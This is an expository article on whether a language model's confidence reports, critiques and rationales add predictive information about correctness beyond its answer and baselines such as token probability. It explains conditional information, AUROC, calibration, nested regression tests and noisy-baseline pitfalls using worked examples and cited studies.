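# Do a language model's confidence reports, critiques and rationales add information beyond its answer?

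## What does it mean for a second output to add information?

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. When asked a question, it normally writes an answer, but users and developers often also want to know how sure the model is, what might be wrong with the answer, and why the model chose it. They then act on the replies. A hospital might send low-confidence answers to a doctor, and a programmer might let a coding agent continue because it reviewed its own work and found no fault. Whether this is sensible depends on whether the extra output adds information beyond the answer and the other signals that are easy to obtain with it.

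Suppose a user asks a model when the Suez Canal opened, and it answers "1869". When asked for its confidence, the model gives 95 out of 100. When asked to criticize its answer, it says that 1869 is the year of the opening ceremony, that a reader might confuse it with 1859, when digging began, and that the answer stands. When asked for its reasons, it says that digging began in 1859 and took ten years. The user can also ask for other ratings, such as the question's difficulty from 1 to 10, which the model rates a 2. Here "1869" is the primary answer, and the confidence, critique, rationale and difficulty rating are auxiliary outputs. All four seem to support the answer, but a model that had wrongly answered "1859" might have produced four that sounded just as sure.

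### Redundancy and conditional information

A is the primary answer, Z is the auxiliary output, and Y is the outcome to predict, usually 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The baseline B is what the observer has before seeing Z, either the answer alone or the answer together with other signals. Z is redundant when Y is independent of Z given B. This means that among cases with the same B, Z has the same distribution whether the answer is right or wrong.

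The clearest case of a second output that adds no information is a fixed transformation of the baseline, such as when a program converts a displayed probability of 0.95 into a confidence of 95. A rationale can likewise just restate the question and answer. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022), which presents a method for scoring rationales, builds "vacuous rationales" by combining the question and answer into one sentence. If the question is where mushrooms keep fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", the vacuous rationale is that mushrooms keep fresh in the refrigerator.

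The usual measure of what Z adds is conditional mutual information:

I(Y; Z | B) = H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, Z)

H is entropy, the uncertainty about Y measured in bits (a fair coin toss has one bit). The formula takes the uncertainty that remains once B is known and subtracts the uncertainty that remains once both B and Z are known. The result is never negative, and it is zero exactly when Z is redundant.

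Whether a second output adds information depends on the outcome it is used to predict as well as the baseline it is compared with. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones, but more clearly separated answers the model later stood by from those on which it later abstained.

### A report that tracks accuracy and adds nothing

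One common baseline is token-probability confidence. Before writing each token, the model computes a probability for every token it could write next, and an observer with access to these numbers can see how probable the answer was. For a multiple-choice question, the confidence is the probability of the option letter. Longer answers need a single number that summarizes their token probabilities, such as the average log-probability, the lowest log-probability, or the log-probability of the first token.

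In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers, 600 have a high token probability, and 80% of these are correct. The other 400 have a low token probability, and 40% of these are correct. The model also reports whether it is confident in each answer. It reports confidence in 540 of the 600 and 100 of the 400, and within each group, accuracy is the same whether or not it reports confidence.

| | Model says "confident" | Model does not | 
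|---|---|---|
| High token probability | 432 of 540 right (80%) | 48 of 60 right (80%) |
| Low token probability | 40 of 100 right (40%) | 120 of 300 right (40%) |
| All answers | 472 of 640 right (74%) | 168 of 360 right (47%) |

The report adds no information for someone who already has the token probability. The difference in the bottom row, 74% against 47%, looks like good evidence that the model can judge its own work, but the rows above it show that the difference arises because the report correlates with token probability, which correlates with correctness.

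Since 64% of the answers are right overall, a person with no other information has 0.94 bits of uncertainty about whether each one is right. The model's confidence report alone removes 0.05 bits. The token-probability group alone removes 0.12 bits, and adding the report removes no more. But someone who already has the report still gains about 0.07 bits from the token-probability group.

A small change to the table would make the confidence report useful. Suppose only 32 of the 60 answers in the upper right cell are correct, along with 448 of the 540 in the cell beside it. Among high-probability answers, the "confident" ones are then right 83% of the time and the rest 53%, so the report adds information. The overall figures in the bottom row barely change, to 76% and 42%. People usually quote these overall figures, but nobody could tell the two situations apart from them.

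Showing that the report differs from the baseline does not establish that it adds information either. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) fitted six summaries of token probability to Gemma 3's stated confidence, and together they explained only 10% of its variance. The other 90% may be new information about the answer, but it could also be noise. The 60 hesitant answers in the upper row of the table also depart from their token probability, and those departures are unrelated to correctness.

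### Ranking and calibration

Most studies score a confidence signal by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is easier to understand as a probability. Draw one correct answer and one wrong answer at random: the AUROC is the chance that the correct one has the higher score. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives the form that also covers ties, where C⁺ and C⁻ are the confidences of the correct and the wrong answer:

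AUROC = P(C⁺ > C⁻) + ½ P(C⁺ = C⁻)

A value of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect ranking. The second term matters a great deal for a yes/no report because many pairs tie, nearly half of them for the "confident" report above. In the table, the "confident" report scores 0.64, the high/low token probability scores 0.71, and the best use of both together also scores 0.71.

Calibration is a different property. A model's confidences are calibrated if, for every p, a share p of the answers given confidence p is correct. A model that gave all 1,000 answers a confidence of 64% would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidences would not help find the wrong ones, because every pair would tie and the AUROC would be 0.5. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) warn about this case in *CALIBER* when they introduce calibration error as a measure. Psychologists make the same distinction in people,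 as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, and call the ranking property metacognitive sensitivity.

Real models can approach the useless case of constant confidence without being well calibrated. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of how six models misjudge an author's age, DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88 out of 100 with a standard deviation of only 5.2, which left little variation to correlate with correctness. Three other models in the study were more confident when they were wrong. Their confidence reports are more informative, because an observer who knew about this pattern and could count on it to persist could reverse the scale.

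Stretching or squeezing a confidence scale changes calibration but does not change how the answers are ranked. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) gives a short proof. AUROC depends only on which score in each pair is larger, or whether they tie, and a strictly increasing function preserves both order and ties. Suppose a model attached 99% to the 600 high-probability answers and 98% to the other 400. Its AUROC would be 0.71, the same as if it had used the true rates of 80% and 40%. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, would be 0.35 instead of 0.19 (lower is better). Replacing the two stated values with the true rates would therefore greatly improve the Brier score without adding any information. Rounding can change the AUROC because it is not strictly increasing and creates ties.

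A good AUROC for Z alone does not show that Z adds anything to B. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues, 2026) gives two contrasting examples. Its baseline converts text into a numerical representation of meaning and measures how close a model's reasoning is to the answer option it leads to. On medical exam questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.751 by itself and raised the baseline's AUROC by 0.002. On the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence had a slightly lower AUROC by itself, 0.738, but raised the baseline's by 0.112.

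### The ladder of baselines

A second output is redundant only relative to some baseline, and we can order these baselines from weak to strong.

The bare answer is the weakest baseline. If an observer sees only that the model picked option C, almost any sign of how the model handled the question will improve the observer's prediction.

Now suppose the observer also sees the question. Some questions are hard for every model, and an observer who can judge difficulty directly learns little from a confidence report that only reflects how hard the question looks. Finlay and colleagues distinguish two quantities that confidence can estimate. Before a model has reasoned, its confidence can only estimate the chance that it will solve the question. Afterwards, it can estimate whether this particular answer is right. If a model tries a question ten times and succeeds six times, a perfect estimate of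 the first kind is 60% for all ten attempts, so it can't distinguish the six correct answers from the four wrong ones.

The next comparison is with token probabilities, and in the invented example the report adds no information beyond them. They are a strong baseline. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, a token-probability measure varied with correctness considerably more than stated confidence did. But many users can't see token probabilities because, as Boubnovski Martell and colleagues point out, most commercial services don't supply them. For those users, the report in the table adds its full 0.05 bits.

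For a stronger baseline, the observer can ask the model the same question several times and measure sample agreement, the share of answers that match the most common one. Four replies of "1869" out of five give 0.8. Each sample takes a full run of the model, and agreement misses errors that the model repeats consistently. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested two model families on 100 trivia questions. In four of one family's nine errors and two of the other's eight, all the extra samples agreed with the wrong answer. Stated confidence did much better than agreement there, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 against 0.765 and 0.790, though with so few errors the figures are fragile. An output that outperforms the baseline on its own must also add information to it, since an observer with both could ignore the baseline.

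An output can add information to the baseline even if it performs no better than the baseline, or worse. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) averaged the agreement among eight samples with the confidence the model stated in them. On humanities questions, the two signals scored 0.713 and 0.726 alone and 0.770 together. Averaging them would not have raised the score if one had merely restated the other.

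The strictest comparison is with another model's judgement. Another model that knows the subject can often tell that an answer is wrong, and it can also guess which questions are difficult. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found that other models' internal states predicted a model's correctness about as well as its own states did on most full test sets. The model's own states predicted better on factual questions that one model got right and the other wrong, but never in mathematics. To add information beyond another model's judgement, an output must contain something specific to the model that produced it.

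Each rung removes one reason why Z might be associated with Y. If confidence tracks correctness only because both depend on the question's difficulty, it passes the first rung and fails the second. But higher rungs are not always harder to pass. For example, a model might state confidences around 90 on history, where it is often wrong, and around 60 on arithmetic, where it is nearly always right. Pooled over both subjects, its confidence may look useless or even misleading. Once the observer can see which subject a question belongs to, differences in confidence within each subject may be informative, so an output that failed a lower rung can pass a higher one.

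### Can the same weights produce anything new?

One might object that these measurements are unnecessary because a model's confidence report or critique cannot add information to its answer, since the same weights (the numbers fixed in training) produce all of them. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) discuss the same concern about models that learn from their own evaluations. They trace it to the data-processing inequality, a theorem stating that processing data cannot increase the information the data hold about something else.

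The objection is correct for an observer who has the question, the answer, the weights and unlimited computing time. This observer could compute the probability of every confidence report or critique the model might produce. Only the randomness of sampling would remain unknown, and that is unrelated to the truth, so Z adds no information about the truth.

But this proves too much, because such an observer doesn't need the model at all. The ideal predictor in Shannon's theory may use any function of the question and answer, including the answer key. For questions with a definite answer, H(Y | B) is therefore already zero at the second rung, and a flawless check of a mathematical proof counts as adding no more information than a random number. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) encounter a version of this problem with rationales in *RORA*. When the baseline already reveals the outcome, a rationale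 can't add anything.

Real readers have neither the weights nor the time. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build that limit into the definition. They fix a class V of predictors that the observer is able to use, and define the uncertainty H_V(Y | B) as the lowest average log-loss that any predictor in V achieves from B. (Log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what actually happened.) Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extend this to information beyond a baseline:

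I_V(Z → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, Z)

This quantity is Shannon's conditional information when V contains every possible function, and usable information when V is smaller. To estimate usable information, one fits the best predictor in V from B alone and the best one from B and Z together, then compares their losses on fresh data. When V is the class of logistic regressions, this comparison is closely related to the likelihood-ratio test for nested regressions.

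The second predictor must receive B as well as Z. Many studies instead compare a predictor that uses only Z with one that uses only B, and Hewitt and colleagues show how this comparison can mislead. A signal that captured only what the baseline misses would perform worse than the baseline, because what the baseline misses is usually rare. For example, a critique that identified only a few confident errors would predict much less than token probability does, but might still be the most valuable signal to add to it.

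Under this definition, computation can create information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. In Shannon's sense, it holds as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, but a reader without the key can use practically none of it until the message is decrypted. For a smaller example, suppose B is two fair coin tosses, coded 0 and 1, and Y is 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. A logistic regression, which can only add up weighted inputs, predicts Y from the two tosses no better than chance. If it is also given Z, a note of whether the tosses differ, it gains one bit of information about Y, even though Z is a fixed function of B. Z adds nothing for a predictor that can compare the tosses itself. A gain may therefore reflect the crudeness of the predictor more than any merit in the output.

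A critique may use the same weights as the answer, but it involves a different computation. Huang and colleagues describe the gain from self-evaluation as computational, because it draws out knowledge that is already in the model but hard to reach. They start from the observation that models are often better at verifying a response than at generating one. A critique comes from a second run of the model with the finished answer as input, and that run may or may not find a contradiction that the first one missed. Its value also depends on the reader. The remark that digging at Suez began in 1859 might help someone with no other source, but would add little for a historian.

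## How do regression tests measure what a second output adds?

Decades before language models existed, psychologists and economists used ordinary regressions to compare predictions with and without a new measure. Researchers now apply these methods to language models.

### Psychological tests and economic forecasts

*The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment* (Hunsley and Meyer, 2003) credits Sechrest with proposing incremental validity in 1963. Sechrest argued that a test meant for practical use must improve on predictions from data that psychologists already collect routinely, not just on chance. At a minimum, the test had to add to a brief case history, simple biographical facts and a short interview. Sechrest also wanted it to add to simpler and cheaper tests. In a 1984 review that Hunsley and Meyer summarize, adding costly videotapes of interviews to the transcripts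 did not make judgements more valid.

Researchers usually test whether a new measure adds information with hierarchical regression. They enter the predictors that are easier to obtain first and the new measure last, and see how much the prediction improves. In one study that Hunsley and Meyer describe, researchers predicted students' reading and mathematics achievement from their scores on the parts of an intelligence test. They entered each student's average score first, then the spread of the scores, then the shape of the profile. The spread did not significantly improve the prediction, but the shape did, even though all three measures came from the same test.

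Economists had the same problem with competing forecasts. Fair and Shiller (1990), in *Comparing Information in Forecasts from Econometric Models*, regressed what happened on what two models had predicted:

actual change = α + β × (forecast 1) + γ × (forecast 2) + error

If forecast 1 already contains everything useful in forecast 2, γ should be zero. If each has something the other lacks, both coefficients should differ from zero, and if both forecasts are noise, both should be zero. Some earlier methods forced the coefficients to sum to one, which rules out this last case, so Fair and Shiller did not. They also required each forecast to use only data from before the period it predicted. Otherwise, a model with as many parameters as observations would fit its own data perfectly and get a coefficient of 1 however bad it was.

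Fair and Shiller (1988), in *The Informational Content of Ex Ante Forecasts*, compared forecasts of real gross national product over 40 quarters. When they entered the forecasts of two commercial firms in the same regression, neither coefficient was significant, though each was significant when paired with some other forecasts. The two firms' forecasts were too similar for the regression to separate their contributions. Two nearly identical forecasts can therefore both have insignificant coefficients even when dropping both would make predictions much worse.

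A forecast with a negative coefficient can also contain useful information. The firms' forecasts got negative weights when the regression also included a survey of forecasters that came out later in the quarter. Fair and Shiller explain how this could happen. Suppose the best early forecast is X₁ and later news should raise it by X₂, but only a third of the survey's respondents use the news. The survey average is then X₁ + X₂/3. The best forecast, X₁ + X₂, equals three times the survey average minus twice the early forecast. The early forecast is out of date, but subtracting it lets the regression isolate the news and give it full weight.

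### Testing the larger model

Correctness is a yes/no outcome, so the usual choice is logistic regression, which models the log-odds that an answer is right. With p for the probability of a correct answer, the two models are:

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁B

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁B + β₂Z + β₃BZ

Setting β₂ and β₃ to zero in the larger model gives the smaller one, so statisticians call the two models nested. The product term BZ lets the weight on a confidence report vary with the baseline. Many studies leave out this term and test β₂ alone.

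Fitting a model means choosing the coefficients that make the observed outcomes most probable, and that probability is the model's likelihood. The larger model always fits the data at least as well, so the test checks whether the improvement is greater than chance would explain. The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods. If Z is redundant, in large samples the statistic follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each added coefficient, as *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* sets out for medical tests. With two added coefficients, it would then average 2 and exceed 5.99 in 5% of samples.

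Another example has 1,000 new answers, with the same group sizes as the redundant example. The high-probability answers are again 80% right and the low-probability ones 40% right, but the model's report now separates right answers from wrong ones within each row.

| | Model says "confident" | Model does not |
|---|---|---|
| High token probability | 459 of 540 right (85%) | 21 of 60 right (35%) |
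| Low token probability | 64 of 100 right (64%) | 96 of 300 right (32%) |
| All answers | 523 of 640 right (82%) | 117 of 360 right (33%) |

The likelihood-ratio statistic is about 97.9 on 2 degrees of freedom. If the report were redundant, a value at least this high would occur less than once in a billion trillion samples. For the redundant table, the statistic is exactly zero.

The same number also gives the conditional information. When a model gives every group its own accuracy, as both models do here, its log-likelihood is −N times the entropy that remains in the outcome, where N is the number of answers. The statistic is therefore 2N times the drop in entropy:

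2(log L_larger − log L_smaller) = 2N × [H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, Z)] = 2N × I(Y; Z | B)

*Mutual Information second order expansion is the Pearson's chi-square statistic* (2026) gives this identity for a single table without a baseline. *Statistical inference of lead-lag at various timescales between asynchronous time series* (2022) derives the conditional form to test whether the past of one series helps predict another. Dividing 97.9 by 2,000 gives 0.049 nats per answer. A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. It equals 1.44 bits, so the report adds 0.07 bits of information per answer beyond the token probability.

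### Measures of the size of the gain

Log loss, AUROC and McFadden's R² measure the same improvement. McFadden's R² is the fraction by which a model reduces log loss relative to a model that uses only the overall accuracy.

| Predictor | Log loss (nats) | McFadden R² | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy only | 0.653 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Token probability | 0.569 | 0.129 | 0.71 |
| Confidence report | 0.531 | 0.187 | 0.75 |
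| Both | 0.521 | 0.203 | 0.77 |

These figures come from the same data that supplied the accuracies, which overstates the larger model's advantage. Fitting both models on some of the answers and computing log loss on the rest avoids this problem. Here the gain on fresh answers would be only about 0.002 nats smaller, because the models have at most four coefficients and 1,000 answers to fit them. With thousands of inputs, such as a numerical representation of a whole critique, a large gain on the fitted data could disappear on fresh answers. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues guard against this with two layers of cross-validation. They fit a logistic regression on four fifths of the questions to turn each signal into a score, apply it to the remaining fifth, and then combine the scores in the same way.

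Held-out log loss also works for models that have no likelihood-ratio test. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* makes the gain in likelihood the first criterion for a new medical predictor, and notes that machine-learning models often use cross-entropy (another name for log loss) instead.

A change in AUROC describes a gain well but is a poor test of whether the gain is real. Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011), in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, show this by simulation. They generated data for 500 patients with an established marker and a new one, fitted logistic models with and without the new marker, and repeated this 2,000 times in each setting. When the new marker added nothing, the likelihood-ratio test wrongly found an improvement in about 5% of runs, which is the intended rate. The DeLong test, a common test of whether two AUROCs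 differ, did so in at most 0.6%. Because the DeLong test is so conservative, it also misses real improvements. In one setting where the new marker did help, the DeLong test detected the improvement in 10% of runs, compared with 60% for the likelihood-ratio test.

Many medical papers ran both tests and reported that a marker predicted disease independently but did not improve accuracy. In one, the inflammation marker interleukin 6 was a significant predictor of heart disease (p = 0.03), but the rise in AUROC from 0.773 to 0.783 was not significant. Vickers and colleagues point out that both tests address the same null hypothesis, that the marker and the outcome are independent given the established predictors. The results therefore conflict, and the AUROC test is the less reliable one. A study of language models that finds no significant change in AUROC has only weak evidence that an output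 is redundant, at least if it fitted and compared its regression models on the same answers.

### Unique and shared variance

In the table above, the report alone has a McFadden R² of 0.187 but raises the baseline's by only 0.075. The rest of its predictive value overlaps with token probability. The overlap follows from three regressions, one with each signal alone and one with both:

- unique to the report: 0.203 − 0.129 = 0.075 (after rounding)
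- unique to token probability: 0.203 − 0.187 = 0.017 (after rounding)
- shared: 0.203 − 0.075 − 0.017 = 0.112 (after rounding)

More than half of what the two signals explain together is shared. Hierarchical regression credits all of the shared part to whichever predictor enters first, which is why Hunsley and Meyer call it a stringent test of the predictor added later. If the report entered first, it would be credited with 0.187 and token probability with only 0.017. Both orders are correct, but the right one to use depends on the question. A developer who already logs token probabilities is deciding whether to request a report as well, so token probability should enter first.

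Hunsley and Meyer suggest judging an increment by the share of a measure's predictive value that overlaps with the baseline. For the confidence report, this share is 0.112 out of 0.187, or 60%. That much overlap may be acceptable for a report that takes a few extra tokens, but too high for a critique that takes more tokens than the answer.

The shared part can be negative. In the earlier coin-toss example, neither toss alone helps predict whether the two differ, but a regression with both tosses and their product predicts it perfectly, so the shared part is minus one. "Shared variance" is therefore just the remainder of a subtraction, and a small or negative value may mean that the signals are useful only in combination.

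The split also depends on which outcome is being predicted. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* divides McFadden's R² among a verbal rating, a numerical rating and token probability, first for whether the answer is right and then for whether the model will later abstain. The ratings added very little to token probability in predicting correctness, but a good deal in predicting abstention.

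### Residualising

Another test removes the part of an output that the baseline predicts and checks whether the remainder is related to correctness. In the example, the model says "confident" for 90% of high-probability answers and 25% of low-probability ones. If "confident" is scored as 1 and its absence as 0, the remainder is the score minus 0.90 in the upper row and minus 0.25 in the lower. A "confident" report therefore leaves +0.10 in the upper row and +0.75 in the lower, where such reports are rarer. A missing report leaves −0.90 and −0.25. The remainder averages +0.08 for right answers and −0.14 for wrong ones. In the redundant table, both averages are zero.

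A remainder can be tested against several outcomes. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* uses the remainder left after removing token probability from stated confidence to separate explanations of why stated confidence predicts a later decision to abstain. If stated confidence is just a noisy reading of the evidence in the token probabilities, the remainder should predict neither correctness nor abstention. If stated confidence contains further evidence about the answer, the remainder should predict correctness. If it combines the evidence in the token probabilities with a separate readiness to stand by answers, the remainder should predict abstention but not correctness. The study found roughly this last pattern. When it instead removed stated confidence from token probability, the remainder still predicted correctness.

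Subtraction makes the remainder's average unrelated to the baseline, but the shape of its distribution can still differ between baseline groups. In the redundant table, the remainder has an AUROC of 0.57 even though the report adds nothing. Large positive remainders occur only in the low-probability row and large negative ones only in the high-probability row, so the ranking still gives information about which row an answer came from. A modest AUROC for a remainder therefore does not prove that it contains new information. It is safer to put the remainder into a regression together with the baseline, or to compare right and wrong answers within each baseline group.

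A regression can also use the question's difficulty as the baseline it removes. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues estimated difficulty without using the model under study, then removed it from three confidence signals, including the model's stated confidence. The combined remainders had AUROCs from 0.50 to 0.72 across 18 combinations of models and tests. They conclude that the signals reflect more than difficulty, which holds for the upper end of that range, but at 0.50 the remainders did no better than chance.

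### Metacognitive information

Psychologists who study how well people judge their own answers have arrived at a similar measure. Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, proposes meta-I, the mutual information between confidence and correctness:

meta-I = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

In one of Dayan's examples, a participant judged which way a briefly shown pattern was tilted and was right in 855 of 998 trials. At that accuracy, there are 0.593 bits of uncertainty about whether the answer on a typical trial was right. The participant was right in 415 of 420 high-confidence trials and 440 of 578 low-confidence ones. Knowing the participant's confidence reduces the uncertainty by 0.094 bits.

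A confidence report can remove at most H(Y), the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct, which is 1 bit for someone who is right half the time and 0.14 bits for someone who is right 98% of the time. One of Dayan's normalised versions of meta-I therefore divides it by H(Y), which gives 16% for this participant. If a regression fits a separate accuracy for each confidence level, this ratio equals McFadden's R², so the report in the 1,000-answer example scores 0.187 on both.

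Estimates of information from finite samples are too high on average, because chance differences between groups look like information. The usual correction, a shuffled null, randomly reassigns the confidence values among the answers, which destroys any link with correctness, and then recomputes the information. The average over many shuffles estimates the bias, and the share of shuffles that match or exceed the real value gives a p-value. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) used 2,000 shuffles on 224,000 answers from four small open models, with the average log-probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence. After correction, this confidence removed 15% to 30% of the uncertainty about correctness on TriviaQA.

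Cacioli's study also shows how much these figures depend on correct grading. Earlier versions reported that ranking the four models by how informative their confidence was exactly reversed their ranking by accuracy. But the automatic grader had often marked correct answers wrong when they appeared inside longer sentences, and it missed 53% of one wordy model's correct answers. With better grading, the relation weakened on TriviaQA and disappeared on a second set of questions.

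Meta-I does not condition on a baseline such as token probability, so a high value does not show that confidence adds information beyond it. The redundant report has a meta-I of 0.05 bits, which would be well above the value expected from ordinary shuffling. A test for added information has to shuffle the reports separately within the high-probability and low-probability rows. This preserves the link between report and token probability and removes only the remaining link between report and correctness. The corresponding normalised measure divides the conditional information by H(Y | B). In the informative example, token probability leaves 0.82 bits of uncertainty about correctness, and the report removes 0.07 of them, or about 9%.

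### What meta-d′ adds and assumes

Suppose a model has to say whether a film review is positive or negative. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, assumes that the model gets some amount of evidence from each review and compares it with a cutoff. In the standard version, the evidence from positive reviews and the evidence from negative reviews follow two bell curves of equal width, and d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. If d′ is 1 and the cutoff is midway between the centres, 69% of answers are right.

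An ideal observer would base its confidence on the same evidence as its answer, and be most confident when that evidence lies far from the cutoff. So d′ also determines how well the observer's confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) explains that confidence captures all the evidence behind the answer when the ratio is 1, loses some of it when the ratio is lower, and draws on additional information when the ratio is higher.

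The M-ratio therefore adjusts for skill at the task, while AUROC does not. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) tested three models on three two-choice tasks, one of which was to detect whether a "the" had been deleted from a sentence. GPT-5's d′ on that task was more than twice that of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp or Mistral-Medium-2508. GPT-5 therefore had more evidence on which to base its confidence, so a higher AUROC would not by itself show better self-assessment. All three models had M-ratios between 0.5 and 1 on every task.

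An M-ratio does not replace a nested regression, because it measures confidence against the evidence behind the answer, which researchers do not observe but reconstruct from the pattern of errors, using the theory. It also combines the evidence lost and gained into one net figure. Dayan simulates an observer whose confidence uses a noisy copy of the original evidence and a signal of its own. If that observer lost much of the original evidence and gained a little new evidence, the M-ratio could be below 1 even though the confidence added information.

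The method also assumes a choice between two alternatives, which Cacioli points out that open-ended questions don't offer. Treating "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives makes d′ and meta-d′ functions of the same table, which forces their ratio close to 1 whatever the model does. The correction for skill is imperfect even in two-choice tasks. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures on data from people, found that many depended strongly on task performance, and concluded that none was perfect.

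### From information to decisions

An abstention rule shows the practical value of the report's 0.07 bits. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses a point, and abstaining scores zero, so the best rule is to answer whenever the chance of being right exceeds 50%. With token probability alone, the system gives the 600 high-probability answers, 480 right and 120 wrong, and scores 360 points. With the report as well, it withholds the 60 hesitant answers in the upper row and gives the 100 confident ones in the lower row. The score rises to 406 points, with 43 more right answers (523) and 3 fewer wrong ones (117).

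The report's value depends on the penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses three points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%, and using the report raises the score from 120 to 216. If a wrong answer loses only 0.4 points, the threshold is 29%. Every group in the table is above that, so the rule gives all 1,000 answers with or without the report, and the report's 0.07 bits don't improve the score.

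Cacioli found that, among four real models, those with more informative confidence signals gained more from abstaining. When each model kept only the half of its answers with the highest token probability, accuracy rose by 26 percentage points for the model with the most informative signal and 17 points for the model with the least informative. Ranking the models by gain gave the same order as ranking them by normalised meta-I, though four models are weak evidence. AUROC also gave the same order.

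A second output may add information that is clearly statistically significant without changing any decision. In the example, suppose the user starts with the report and adds token probability. The likelihood-ratio statistic is 21.8, which a redundant signal would reach less than once in 50,000 samples. But at a threshold of 50%, adding token probability changes no decisions, because both "confident" groups are above the threshold and both hesitant groups are below it.

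A large sample can make almost any difference significant, because the statistic grows in proportion to the number of answers. With 1,000 answers, an output must add about 0.004 bits in the sample to be significant at the 5% level. With a million answers, 0.000004 bits is enough. Suppose 600,000 of the million answers are high-probability. The 540,000 "confident" ones among them are right 80.1% of the time, and the other 60,000 are right 79.1% of the time. Among the remaining 400,000 answers, confident ones are right as often as the others. The statistic is about 33, far beyond what chance would produce, but the report adds only 0.00002 bits. It changes whether to abstain only for a user whose threshold lies between 79.1% and 80.1%.

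Servajean and Servajean, who ran 10,000 or 20,000 trials per task, dealt with this by defining a range of differences too small to matter. They counted an effect only if it was statistically significant and lay outside that range. Several differences between models' M-ratios were significant but fell within it. Vickers and colleagues recommend going further, checking first a new predictor's significance in the regression, then the change in AUROC, and finally its effect on decisions. The psychologist Paul Meehl asked for something similar in 1959, before the term "incremental validity" existed. According to Hunsley and Meyer, he wanted to know whether the better prediction led to better treatment for the patient.

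## What can make these tests give the wrong verdict?

Even when the regression is fitted correctly, other errors can make a redundant auxiliary output look useful or hide a real gain.

### Noisy baselines

Suppose sample agreement and stated confidence both reflect one underlying quantity, how well the model knows the answer, and each adds its own random error. Psychologists call the share of a measure's variance that comes from the underlying quantity its reliability. Say both measures have a reliability of 0.6, and the underlying quantity correlates at 0.5 with the outcome, here a grader's score so that ordinary regression applies. Either measure alone then correlates with the outcome at 0.5 × √0.6 = 0.39, which gives an R² of 0.15. The two measures correlate with each other at 0.6, so together they give:

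R² = 2 × 0.15 / (1 + 0.6) = 0.1875

Adding stated confidence raises R² by a quarter, and its t-statistic would be about 6.8 with 1,000 answers, even though it measures nothing beyond what sample agreement already measures. R² rises because the errors in two noisy measurements partly cancel. A second, equally reliable set of samples would have raised it by exactly the same amount.

The gain in prediction is real, and a developer who can't draw more samples can use it. But it doesn't imply that the model has information about its own accuracy that is missing from its samples.

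Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, calculated how often regression leads to this false conclusion. When two measures of the same quantity each have a reliability of 0.8, and the quantity's true correlation with the outcome is 0.5, both coefficients are significant in more than 65% of studies with 300 participants. The rate approaches 100% as samples grow, because more data do not make each measurement less noisy. Reporting estimates instead of p-values does not help either. In one of their cases, the average estimate of the partial correlation was 0.22, when the true value was 0.01.

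Westfall and Yarkoni also criticize a related argument, that a new measure is better than an old one because only the new one is significant when both are in the regression. Even when the two contribute equally, this result can occur in 50% to 65% of samples at the worst sample sizes. To show that stated confidence is better than token probability, a researcher has to test the difference between their contributions directly.

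Westfall and Yarkoni's main remedy is a structural equation model, which estimates each underlying quantity from several indicators and so accounts for the noise in them. They tried it on data from 604 people who had taken two personality inventories, both with scales for extraversion, conscientiousness and openness. In ordinary regressions, the two versions of the same trait appeared to independently predict many of 60 kinds of behaviour. In the structural equation model, they almost never did. For stated confidence, the indicators could be a language model's answers to several differently worded requests. If only one measurement is available, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis over a range of assumed reliabilities.

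This requires a lot of data. In their simulation with two closely related predictors, detecting a partial correlation of 0.1 with 80% power took about 800 observations when the control was noise-free, 1,600 when its reliability was 0.8, and probably tens of thousands when its reliability was 0.4.

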